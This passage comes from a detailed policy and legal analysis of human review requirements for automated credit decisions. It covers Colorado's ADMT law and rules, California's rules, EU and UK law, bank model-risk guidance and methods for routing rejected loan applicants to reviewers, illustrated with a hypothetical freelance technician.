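The dispute over "basic human need" was probably about whether lenders would have to justify their refusals. SIFMA wanted the term to mean only food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and asked the state to clarify that it did not cover lending. Excluding lending makes more sense for a holiday loan than for one that pays for rent arrears or urgent dental treatment. But a lender often does not know how the borrower will spend the money, so a rule that depended on each loan's purpose could be hard to apply.

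SIFMA also asked to handle reviews centrally, without a separate channel for each product. This seems reasonable, and applicants might benefit if a central team saw the same error in several products. SIFMA also wanted loan servicing and debt collection excluded, but PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules expressly include both, so the law covers automated decisions about existing accounts. A borrower whose income fell between contracts could have rights if a system refused him easier repayment terms.

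The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026), which represents consumer lenders, objected mainly to the timetable. It warned that its members could have two months or less between the final rules and the start date to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to the evidence and set up a way to track cases. AFSA expected that even the easiest way to comply with the notice rules, sending a separate Colorado disclosure with the federal notice, would require changes to lenders' systems and staff training.

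In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) also asked for more time on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, either at least twelve months after the final rules or staged deadlines. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw objected that this statement did not bind the state or specify which violations it covered. He also criticised the department for not publishing an estimate of compliance costs.

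Consumer groups pushed in the other direction. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) submitted *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. In these comments, the three groups welcomed the state's decision to write rules that protect consumers. They called for stronger rules in October, when a lawyer for EPIC also testified at the public hearing.

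The lenders' complaint about time is persuasive, because a company that hurries to set up a review team may end up with employees who just confirm the system's decisions. But a delay would also harm applicants, who cannot recover a missed loan later. Requiring the notices first and full reviews some months later might have been a fair compromise, although applicants would then have learned why they were rejected before anyone had to listen to their reply.

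#### Enforcement

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, which creates no new right for applicants to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if a correction is possible. This grace period does not apply to companies that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The legislature set aside $46,190 for the department's work in the first budget year, assuming it would need less than half an additional full-time employee. With so few resources, the department will probably look for patterns of violations and leave most individual refusals alone. If a lender ignored his request, the technician could complain to the attorney general but could not make the state act. Under ECOA, by contrast, he could himself sue over a missing or misleading adverse action notice.

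### California's rules and the exemption for financial data

California's rules on automated decisions, which are part of the state's consumer privacy law, also apply from 1 January 2027. They offer more than Colorado's in one respect. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a business must generally either let people opt out of the automated decision or let them appeal afterwards to a person with the authority to overturn it. People can also ask how the system processed their data and what output it produced.

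But the rules cover fewer decisions, because they apply only when the system replaces human decision-making. A lender can therefore avoid them by giving an employee a genuine part in the decision. The rules also cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, whereas Colorado has no minimum size.

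California's rules name lending as one of their subjects, but they give little help to someone whom a lender rejects for a personal loan. The main reason is that the privacy law itself exempts personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That Act covers data that financial companies collect when they provide products for personal, family or household purposes, including the application form, bank records and payment history for an ordinary consumer loan. A separate exemption covers much of the data that credit bureaus supply.

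The exemption applies to the data, not to the lender as a company. A bank must still follow the privacy law when it handles other information, such as data about job applicants or about website visitors who have not asked for a financial product. It may also have to follow the rules on automated decisions when a sole trader applies for a business loan, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act does not cover loans for business purposes.

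In California, the technician might therefore be able to appeal to a human if he wanted the money for a lighting desk, but probably not if he wanted it for his kitchen. The EU's consumer credit directive gives him a human review for the kitchen loan but not for the lighting desk loan.

Colorado's law contains no such general exemption for financial data. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), the law applies to several sets of data that California's rules exempt, and Colorado's rules are likely to influence AI policy more widely for that reason. A lender that operates in many states may find it simpler to offer the Colorado review everywhere than to maintain separate procedures, but it is not required to.

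### Lawsuits and federal preemption

The AI company xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 law in April 2026, before the legislature replaced that law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement has been on hold since then. According to Staney, a court order keeps it on hold until two weeks after the judge rules in the case. Staney adds that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December.

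The order does not change the law's effective date, so lenders will have to offer reviews from 1 January. But because only the attorney general can enforce the law, a lender that refused a review in January would face no immediate consequence, though the state might pursue the violation once the order ended.

Lenders can also argue that federal law overrides, or *preempts*, parts of the state rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups raised possible conflicts with existing laws during the consultation. The most obvious basis for preemption is the FCRA, which bars states from adding requirements on certain subjects, including the duties of a company that rejects someone because of a credit report. In October 2025 the CFPB interpreted these limits on the states broadly, but courts do not have to follow its interpretation.

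That argument is stronger against Colorado's notice requirements than against its human review requirement, since the FCRA does not regulate how a lender reconsiders its own decision. ECOA is less of an obstacle for Colorado because it generally allows state laws that give applicants more protection.

A state law does not bind a national bank if it prevents or significantly interferes with the exercise of the bank's federal powers, which include lending. A bank could also argue that compulsory review of its credit decisions does this. Colorado could answer that the reviewer remains free to confirm the rejection, so the state is not telling the bank whom to lend to. In 2024 the Supreme Court told lower courts to settle such questions by comparing the state law closely with those in earlier cases, so the outcome is hard to predict.

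Politicians in Washington have also tried to stop state AI laws in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law for its rules against algorithmic discrimination.

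An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Colorado has since replaced the law that the president criticised. The new law mainly covers notices, corrections and reviews. It does not specify what a lender's model must predict, so it should be harder to argue that the state is forcing companies to distort their systems' results.

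## What a reviewer must do for the review to count

Colorado's law is unusual in defining the review it grants. The Colorado General Assembly requires a reviewer with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the task, consider the available relevant primary evidence, have enough information to understand the model's output, and not default to that output. The law does not define primary evidence, but for a loan it would presumably include contracts, tax assessments and bank statements, and exclude a score calculated from them.

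Other rules use similar elements for different purposes. California's three-part test of human involvement, which Zweifel-Keegan summarises, determines whether the state's rules on automated decisions apply. In their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection authorities apply much the same standard to human involvement before a decision and to a review afterwards. The UK regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the country's 2025 reform, follows those guidelines closely. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the people who oversee a scoring system.

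| Element | Colorado's law | California's test | EU guidelines on Article 22 | UK guidance | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Training | Required | Must know how to use the output | Competence | Competence | Competence and training |
| Evidence | Relevant, available primary evidence | The output and other relevant information | All relevant data, including what the applicant adds | All input data and other factors | No rule for individual cases |
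| Understanding of the model | Purpose, limitations, types of input, main factors | Must be able to interpret the output | Not specified | Must be able to interpret the output | Abilities and limitations |
| Independence from the output | Must not default to it | Must analyse it | No token gestures | No routine approval | Awareness of automation bias |

### Authority in practice

A lender can easily give reviewers authority on paper, but its other rules may discourage them from using it. Suppose a reviewer needs a manager's signature to approve a rejected applicant, and loses part of a bonus if the borrower later defaults. Nobody would blame that reviewer for turning away a good borrower, so the reviewer's safest course is to confirm every rejection.

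The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* barred upper management from steering the reviewer's decision and required the company to protect the reviewer from retaliation. Whenever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. The attorney general revised the draft in October and adopted the rules in November, so these details may have changed.

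It is unclear who the original decision-maker is when a model automatically rejects an applicant. It could be the manager who chose the model and the cut-off. If so, a reviewer who reports to that manager would not be independent, and many lenders would have to move their review team to another department.

### Knowing what the model can and cannot do

Under Colorado's law, the reviewer must understand the output's intended use and material limitations, the categories of inputs, and the main factors that produced the output. The lender does not have to reveal source code or other trade secrets to meet this requirement. If the lender bought the model, its developer must supply the known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for human review.

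This helps the technician only if someone has already noticed the problem. If the developer never tested the model on freelancers, the documentation will not list them as a limitation. The reviewer then has to work out from the file that "four months in current job" means something different for a person on short contracts. The August draft therefore required training in the subject matter as well as in the model, so that a reviewer could recognise when more evidence would be useful.

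A Dutch case against Uber shows why a company should be able to prove what its reviewers know. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected suspected fraud, and it argued that employees in its risk team had taken part in the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The court therefore treated the deactivations as automated decisions under Article 22. A lender that relied on a nominal review by untrained staff would risk the same result.

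### Which evidence the reviewer must consider

The EU guidelines require the reviewer to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including any additional information from the applicant. If the technician has sent his contracts, the reviewer must therefore consider them as well as the inputs the model used.

Colorado's August draft made the type of review depend on what might have gone wrong. If the system seemed to have malfunctioned, the lender could correct it and repeat the decision. If it had used the wrong factors, lacked important information or dealt with an atypical case, the reviewer would probably have to consider the applicant's own evidence.

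One example in the draft is close to the technician's case. A property company's system predicts that a tenant will not pay the rent, partly because of recorded breaches of the rental agreement. The company had investigated some of these breaches and found the tenant not at fault, but the record omits this. Checking the system would be pointless because it lacks this information, so the reviewer has to look at the tenant's evidence.

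In another example, less favourable to applicants, a shop's system refused a customer a store credit card. Under the draft, it was enough for the reviewer to check that the system had worked properly, see that the customer's credit score was below the minimum, and confirm the refusal.

The example lender could argue that the technician's case resembles the store card case, since its system also worked as designed. The technician would have to respond that the system lacked information about his work and that his career is atypical. If he wrote only "please reconsider my application", a technical check might be enough. The draft did require lenders to let applicants explain their objection and attach evidence when they request a review.

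### Agreeing with the model without deferring to it

A confirmed rejection looks the same whether the reviewer studied the file carefully or never opened it. Under the UK guidance, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) took a different view in its July comments, arguing that human involvement in the original decision depends on whether people have the practical ability and authority to override the system, not on whether they routinely do so.

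The Chamber is right that frequent agreement proves little. Of the 1,000 applicants to whom the example lender's model gives a default probability of 30%, it rejects 950 correctly, so even a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time. But it would be suspicious if the reviewer never overrode the model. If 100 of these applicants, chosen at random, asked for a review, a perfect reviewer would have about a 0.6% chance of finding no mistakes.

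The same difficulty affects Colorado's presumption that a score influenced the decision if an employee saw it. In the October version, the presumption applied only if the decision was also consistent with the score. Crenshaw objected that it would still cover a trained employee who reached the same conclusion independently, and that it would reduce the incentive to involve people at all. A company can rebut the presumption much more easily if it has a record of what else the employee looked at.

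### Oversight under the AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, which will apply to credit scoring from December 2027, do not require a human to check each rejection. Article 14 mainly binds developers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

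Article 14 does require people to check individual results for one type of system. When certain systems identify people remotely by their faces or other physical characteristics, at least two competent people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers included no such requirement for credit scoring, so it would be hard to infer one from the general duty of oversight.

Article 26 requires a lender that uses these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must also monitor the system and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the technician complained about the employment field, the lender might change that input for all applicants, but Article 26 would not require it to reopen his file.

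The lender must also keep the logs that the system generates automatically. A reviewer could use them to find out which version of the model rejected the technician and which data it used. Without the logs, this information might be lost after an update.

### A review that would pass

Suppose the technician asks the example lender for a review and explains that he works on short contracts. The reviewer first asks for his eleven contracts, six years of tax assessments and recent bank statements. The contracts confirm that he worked for 54 of the past 72 months and that two theatres have hired him repeatedly.

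The tax assessments show a total income of 135,000 euros over the six years. That averages 2,500 euros for each month he worked, or 1,875 euros a month if the reviewer counts the gap as months without income. The loan instalment of 300 euros would take up 12% of the higher figure and 16% of the lower one. Both are far below the 30% that the lender would calculate from his single bad month of 1,000 euros.

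An average can hide months in which he could not pay, so the reviewer also examines the bank statements. His essential expenses are about 1,700 euros a month. In an average working month he would have 500 euros left after these and the instalment, but in a month when he earned only 1,000 euros he would be 1,000 euros short. His savings of 4,500 euros would cover four such months in a row, and he has never missed a payment.

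The reviewer then asks about the gap. The technician explains that his parent now lives in a nursing home, so he does not expect to stop working again. The reviewer needs to know whether another gap is likely, but not what illness the parent has.

To find out which inputs produced the 30% default probability, the reviewer changes them one at a time. With three years in the current job instead of four months, the model would have given 9%. The reviewer cannot falsely enter three years in the real application, but the test shows that the four months were the main cause of the rejection.

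The 9% might be too low for a freelancer. Scott found that first-time arrears were 24% higher among self-employed mortgage borrowers in the UK than among employed ones. Raising the 9% by the same proportion gives 11.2%. This estimate is rough, since it applies a figure for British mortgages to a personal loan elsewhere. It is also only just below the 11.8% cut-off, so the savings and the clean payment record matter. The reviewer judges that the applicant is likely to repay and approves the loan.

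Another careful reviewer might offer him a smaller loan or confirm the rejection. If the bank statements had shown several months of unpaid rent, confirming the rejection would probably have been right. The review would count in each case, because the legal tests concern how the reviewer reaches the decision.

Finally, the reviewer writes a note explaining that the four months refer to the current contract, not the technician's work history. The reviewer also records the income calculation, the documents and the reasons for departing from the model. Under Colorado's August draft, the lender would also have to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, and the information about the model that the reviewer could see. The lender's reply to the applicant would have to give reasons specific to the evidence, not just repeat how the model generally works.

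### A review that would fail

A clerk at another lender with the same model receives the same request and documents. The clerk runs the application through the model again, which takes a few seconds. The inputs are unchanged, so the result is again 30% with 97% confidence. The clerk takes this as proof that the rejection was correct and confirms it.

| | The careful reviewer | The clerk |
|---|---|---|
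| Authority | Can approve the loan | Can only pass objections to a manager |
| Evidence | Contracts, tax assessments, bank statements and the applicant's explanation | The model's original inputs |
| Understanding of the model | Knows that the four months raised the estimate most | Sees only the two percentages |
| Judgement | Weighs the new evidence against the estimate | Confirms because 30% is above 11.8% |
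| Reasons | Refer to specific documents | "Reviewed and confirmed" |

The clerk's check fails Colorado's definition because the clerk ignores available primary evidence and defaults to the model's output. It is also the kind of token gesture that the EU guidelines reject. Giving the clerk the power to approve loans would not be enough to fix the check. Rerunning the model makes sense if the lender has corrected an input or repaired a fault, but this lender had done neither.

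### The dispute over Colorado's review rule

Business groups objected that the attorney general was demanding much more than the legislature had. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, a September letter for the US Chamber of Commerce on the August draft, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the law requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. In October he still considered the revised rule too prescriptive. But his summary omits the statute's conditions on primary evidence, understanding the output and not defaulting to it, so the attorney general did not invent those requirements.

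The requirement of an independent reviewer, by contrast, goes beyond the wording of the law. Crenshaw warned that it would be hard to meet for small businesses with few staff and for companies in specialised fields with few qualified reviewers. The draft already partly addressed this objection by requiring an independent reviewer only "whenever feasible". A lender with three employees, unlike a large bank, could have argued that nobody else was available.

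He also opposed a ban on using automated decision-making technology to assist in the review, because he thought it could make reviews very slow and costly for companies with thousands of rejections. The ban would probably still have allowed a reviewer to use software to sort the technician's bank statements and average his income, because the law's definition of this technology excludes calculators, ordinary spreadsheets and tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information.

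But the ban might have excluded other useful tools. A second model that counted all 54 months of work could have given the reviewer an independent estimate. Read literally, the ban might even have covered the reviewer's test of changing one input at a time, which is a good way to identify the main factors behind the score. A better rule would let reviewers use such tools but require them to make their own judgement.

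The draft also stated that fully reversing the original decision indicates that a review was meaningful. Crenshaw feared that regulators would therefore treat upholding a decision as a sign that the review was not meaningful, and asked for a clear statement that agreeing with the system does not in itself make a review meaningless. This request is reasonable because, without such a statement, a lender might approve a few weak applicants just to show that its reviewers sometimes disagree with the model.

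Some other objections concerned the procedure. Under the draft, companies had to suspend an adverse outcome during the review where possible, and Crenshaw mentioned a lender that would have to suspend a credit denial. This would make little difference for a new loan, because the technician would not receive the money while he waited. It could matter more if a system had cut a borrower's existing credit line. Crenshaw also wanted extra time for complex cases in which the lender has to audit the system, and a limit on repeated requests about the same decision.

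Lenders also worry about the cost. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) reports that one member expected to spend more than $200,000 and four to six months on compliance for its hiring decisions alone, although only ten to fifteen of those decisions a year would be covered. That is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year. The figure is a poor guide to consumer credit, where a lender can spread such costs over many more cases. At 5,000 reviews a year, the same sum would come to $40 per review, plus the cost of the reviewers' time.

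#### Reasons and records

The reply to these objections is that a right to appeal is of little use to people who do not know what to appeal against. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of comments filed in October, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill gives the example of a job applicant whose employer cites only "employment information". If the employer had said it counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant could challenge the record, how the employer applied the criterion, or its conclusion.

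The August draft required less. It treated "credit score and length of employment" as a specific enough reason for an adverse decision. Given only that reason, the technician might again defend the wrong part of his record.

The draft also required lenders to give applicants, on request, all the personal data used in the decision, including the model's scores and predictions. Crenshaw objected to a similar provision in the October version because people could use the scores to work out how a lender's model works, and suggested disclosing only the categories of data behind them. But that would tell the technician only "employment". A lender could give him the actual input, four months, without revealing the model's formula.

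Thornhill also wants lenders to distinguish the factors behind a score from their own reasons for acting on it. The technician's four months raised his default probability to 30%, but the lender rejected him because its prices make any loan with a default probability above 11.8% unprofitable. He can use contracts to challenge the first point, but he can do little about the second unless the lender will offer him a smaller loan or a different price.

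The dispute over records is harder to settle. Thornhill asks for records, made at the time, of what the reviewer considered. Crenshaw warned that detailed records could expose companies to unnecessary risk in later lawsuits, and wanted companies to keep only what they need to show compliance. But a lender can hardly show that its reviewer considered the evidence without recording what that evidence was. The law already requires companies to keep, for at least three years, the records reasonably necessary to show compliance.

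Good records also protect lenders that take reviews seriously. A dated note on the applicant's bank statements would give Crenshaw much better evidence to show regulators that a confirmation was genuine than a policy stating that employees may override the model. Consumer advocates thought the October draft was still too lenient. EPIC's lawyer testified that many of the rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility.

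## How banks control their models and choose which rejections a human sees

A bank has to check its credit models even if no applicant asks for a review. Supervisors want these checks because a bad model can lead a bank to make too many bad loans and, in the worst case, to fail. The rules protect the bank and its depositors first. They could still help the technician, because the bank may find the model's error about freelancers when it runs these checks. However, the rules give him no claim of his own.

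### European rules on models and human judgement

EU banks must finance part of their lending with their own capital, so that their owners bear losses before depositors do. With a supervisor's permission, a bank may use its own models to calculate how much capital it needs. A bank that does this sorts its loans into grades by risk, and Article 174 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), known as the Capital Requirements Regulation, sets conditions for the models it uses to sort them.

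One condition is that the bank must complement the model with human judgement and oversight. Its staff must review the model's grades, look for errors caused by the model's weaknesses, and consider "all relevant information not considered by the model". The technician's eleven contracts would be such information. But the article concerns the grading of loans, and it does not require a person to check every grade or reconsider a rejection. It also does not apply to lenders that are not banks, or to banks that calculate their capital with the regulation's standard percentages.

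The other conditions would probably not reveal the error about freelancers either. The training data must represent the bank's actual borrowers, so a bank that has hardly ever lent to freelancers can comply with data that contain hardly any. The model must have no "material biases", but an error that costs the lender about 2,600 euros per 1,000 rejections may not seem material. The bank must also test the model's output against outcomes, but it has no outcomes for people it rejected. The most useful condition requires the bank to check whether its input data are appropriate as well as accurate. Someone who asked whether "months in current job" is an appropriate input for people on short contracts would have found the problem.

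The European Banking Authority (EBA), which issues guidelines for banks and their supervisors, lets bank staff assess qualitative factors, override a model's inputs or override its output, according to a passage reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017). In the technician's case, an employee might replace the four months with a figure for his whole work record, or leave the input alone and lower the 30%. Banks need clear criteria for qualitative factors so that similar borrowers get the same grade.

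Better Regulation's *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters* (2017) says that banks building a model should check whether each input affects the estimate in line with its economic meaning, and analyse how human judgement changes the model's performance. An input such as months in the current job might well fail the first check for freelancers.

The EBA's guidelines on loan origination and monitoring, which have applied since June 2021, deal more directly with the decision to lend. They cover automated credit decisions regardless of how the bank calculates its capital. A bank should understand its model's data, assumptions and limitations, and test the results regularly. It should also have procedures for preventing bias, overriding the model and passing difficult cases to someone more senior. Banks must make every effort to follow the guidelines, but they largely decide for themselves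 which cases are difficult.

### US guidance on model risk

The three US banking agencies made their guidance on models less demanding in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor control of a model leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

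The new guidance replaces the agencies' 2011 guidance, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to the national banks it supervises. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 instructions to examiners on credit scoring models. The agencies left out generative AI and AI agents because these are changing quickly, and planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. The guidance still covers a model like the example lender's, which is built from decision trees.

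The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. The more a bank's business depends on a model, the more thoroughly the bank should examine it, so a credit model that decides thousands of applications would get close attention. But the bank would lose little on each freelancer it wrongly rejected, so these losses would hardly draw attention to the error.

Two of the recommended practices could help anyway. One is "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine the model critically and have enough influence to bring about changes. They need much the same qualities as Colorado's reviewers, but they assess the model rather than individual applications. The other is feedback from the people who use the model, though employees who never see automatically rejected applications have little to report.

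### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the US government's new name for AI in general, though researchers usually reserve the term for AI far more capable than humans. The framework lists credit decisions among the uses that examiners may look at. According to a footnote, the April guidance applies to models that are neither generative nor agents, so the framework is more relevant to generative models and agents. It would suit a lender that let an AI agent collect an applicant's documents and decide the case, but is less relevant to the example lender.

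Under the OCC's main principle, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, and serious consequences may justify more direct human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the framework's two forms of oversight. With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each result before the bank acts on it. With a *human on the loop*, a person monitors the system and can intervene. The choice may depend on the consequences, whether the bank can reverse them, how independently the system acts and the number of cases. Because impact on customers is also a factor in the framework, examiners have a better reason to care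 about a wrongly rejected applicant than they do under the April guidance. A large number of applications, however, would favor monitoring over individual approval. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend a human in the loop for high-risk and medium-risk uses, and a human on the loop only where the risk is low. In their clinical-trial example of a human on the loop, the system handles routine cases and flags those it cannot handle. A lender that copied this arrangement would depend on its model to flag the technician's case as non-routine.

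Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's main objection, that the framework fails to address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason and leaves banks to work out what AI means for fair lending. US law already requires specific reasons for a rejection, and the framework does not change that, so the objection is about whether examiners will check that banks comply. Such checks matter because few applicants can tell that a stated reason is wrong.

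Phillip Basil of Better Markets also complained that the framework omits the ultimate responsibility of a bank's board and senior managers, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The first complaint seems somewhat overstated, because the framework suggests, as an option, that the board and management name accountable executives. The second is stronger, because the OCC writes that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet according to Morrison Foerster the framework also suggests that the board may set one.

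In a broader report a week earlier, Better Markets had called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation whenever a lender uses AI to refuse credit. An audit could help applicants who never complain, if the auditor tested the model on people with unusual employment histories.

### Choosing cases for review

None of these rules specifies which rejected applicants a person should review, so each bank needs its own method. The table shows seven methods applied to the technician's case, with illustrative limits.

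| Method | A person sees the file if | Would a person see the technician's? |
|---|---|---|
| Referral near the cut-off | The default probability is between 8% and 16% | No, his is 30% |
| Deferral at low confidence | Confidence is below 95% | No, it is 97% |
| Learning to defer | Reviewers did better than the model on similar cases | Probably not, for lack of similar cases |
| Test for unusual data | The data differ greatly from past borrowers' | Only if the lender records his contracts |
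| Fixed trigger | The applicant is a freelancer | Yes, if the form asks |
| Random sample | The system draws it, for 5% of rejections | One chance in twenty |
| Review on request | The applicant asks | Yes, if he asks |

#### Referral near the cut-off

Many lenders refer applicants to an employee when their default probability is close to the cut-off, because a small correction can change the decision. The employee would see the applicant with a default probability of 14%, who might need only one more payslip to be approved. The technician's default probability is 18.2 points above the cut-off, so the lender would have to refer a very wide range of scores to include him.

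The method is easy to run and explain, but preventing each mistake saves the lender little money. Someone with a true risk of 10% earns the lender 120 euros on average, and someone with a true risk of 14% costs it 152 euros. The more expensive mistakes involve people whose true risk is far from the estimate, and they can occur at any score.

#### Deferral when confidence is low

The example lender already uses this method, since its system rejects applicants automatically only when confidence is high. The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters and published its best-known form in 1970. Such a machine should decline to identify a character if even the most likely reading is too uncertain. It decides only if

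highest probability ≥ 1 − d

where d is the cost of declining as a share of the cost of an error. Engineers call this the *reject option*. The word "reject" here means declining to decide and has nothing to do with refusing a loan.

For a loan rejection, let q be the system's confidence, L the profit that the lender loses through a wrong rejection, and c the cost of a review. Rejecting without a review costs the lender (1 − q) × L on average. If reviewers make no mistakes, a review is worth its cost only when this is more than c, or

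q < 1 − c/L

Suppose a review costs 40 euros. The lender can earn at most 800 euros on the loan, so c/L is at least 0.05 and the limit for q is at most 95%. At 97% confidence, the expected loss from rejecting the technician is at most 24 euros, even if every wrongly rejected applicant were certain to repay. Under Chow's rule, the lender should not pay 40 euros for a review to prevent that loss.

The calculation is correct, but Chow's rule gives the best result only if the machine's probabilities are right. The lender's system reports 97% for all 50 wrongly rejected freelancers because every version of its model uses the same misleading input. Lowering the cost of a review would not solve this. At 20 euros per review, the limit could rise to 97.5%, just enough to have the technician's case reviewed, along with every other case with his score.

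The result changes if the lender measures uncertainty by the default probability itself, as Sargeant and colleagues do with entropy. When there are only two outcomes, a limit on entropy refers the same applicants as Chow's rule with an equivalent limit on probability. With an entropy limit of 0.8, the system would refer everyone whose default probability is between about 24% and 76%. That includes the technician, whose entropy is 0.88, and the other 999 applicants with a default probability of 30%, but not the applicant at 14%, who is much closer to the cut-off.

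### Routing by uncertainty and discrimination

Sending uncertain cases to a human may also disadvantage the people it is supposed to protect. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant and colleagues examine this risk under UK law, comparing two designs for lenders whose loan officers decide with the help of a model. In *selective abstention*, the officer does not see predictions that are too uncertain and has to decide those cases alone. In *selective friction*, the officer sees every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones.

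The analysis is legal and uses hypothetical cases, not a new experiment. When a model abstains from uncertain predictions, groups with little data get the slower, unaided procedure more often, and the officer loses a prediction that might have been useful despite its uncertainty.

Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this is direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. UK courts have generally required a very close link between the lender's criterion and the characteristic. Here the link is too loose, because entropy also depends on data quality, contradictory inputs and how well the model fits.

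Indirect discrimination is more likely. It occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the lender cannot justify the rule as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. The entropy limit is a neutral rule, and slower, less consistent decisions can be a disadvantage. Preventing wrong rejections is a legitimate aim, but the lender would have to show that unaided officers make fewer mistakes and that less harmful methods would not be enough. Those methods could include recalibrating the model, setting different limits for different groups, or showing the officer the prediction with a warning.

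The 50 freelancers default at a rate of 11%, but the model estimated 30%. If recalibration had corrected their estimate to 11%, their entropy would have been 0.50 rather than 0.88. They would have been below both the entropy limit and the cut-off, and would have got their loans without referral. Sargeant and colleagues consider a discrimination claim stronger when the uncertainty comes from a modelling error like this, because the lender could have corrected it.

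They prefer friction on legal grounds, since every applicant goes through the same procedure and the officer keeps the prediction, but they do not claim that it leads to better decisions. They worry most about an officer who sees a favourable but uncertain prediction, takes the flag as a bad sign and refuses the loan. An officer could also ignore the flag, particularly if it appears on most files. They recommend training and suggest that lenders may have to record the reasons for overrides.

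The argument gives the technician little direct help, because freelance work is not a protected characteristic in the UK. He would have to show that the rule particularly disadvantaged a protected group he belongs to, or that he suffered the same disadvantage alongside such a group. His case also shows a different danger from the one that concerns Sargeant and colleagues, which is that a model marks some people as uncertain too often. If a lender relies on the 97%, the model wrongly marks him as certain, and he gets neither an officer's own judgement nor a yellow flag.

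### Methods that do not depend on the model's confidence

*Learning to defer* uses evidence about the reviewers as well as the model. Developers train the system on past applications that people decided and whose outcomes are known. The system then sends a case to a person if it predicts that the person will do better than the model by enough to justify the cost of the review. In principle, this could identify freelancers as a group on which the model is confidently wrong, but the lender has too little data about them. It has rejected them automatically, so its reviewers have decided very few of their cases, and it has seen even fewer of them repay a loan. The method might work after several years of reviews on request, if reviewers had approved enough freelancers.

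A test for unusual data compares the applicant with past borrowers and ignores the estimated risk. For a single input, the simplest version is

distance = |applicant's value − average| / standard deviation

and the lender might refer anyone with a distance above 3. Suppose past borrowers had been in their current job for an average of 60 months, with a standard deviation of 50. The technician's four months give a distance of only 1.1, so he looks ordinary. If the lender also recorded the number of work contracts in the past six years, and past borrowers had an average of 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, his eleven contracts would give a distance of 6. The test therefore works only if the lender collects the information that makes him unusual. It would also flag people who are unusual in ways that hardly matter, such as those with very high incomes. A second model with different inputs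 could serve the same purpose.

With a fixed trigger, the lender decides in advance which rejections a person will review, for example those of freelancers, applicants with more than three employers in six years, or applicants with a gap of over a year. The technician meets all three conditions. A lender can add such a rule without changing its model, and applicants can understand it. But somebody has to think of each group first, and a trigger for freelancers would miss a seasonal hotel worker with an employment contract. The lender should probably apply the trigger only after the model has recommended rejection. Otherwise, freelancers whom the model would have approved would have to wait for an employee and might be refused.

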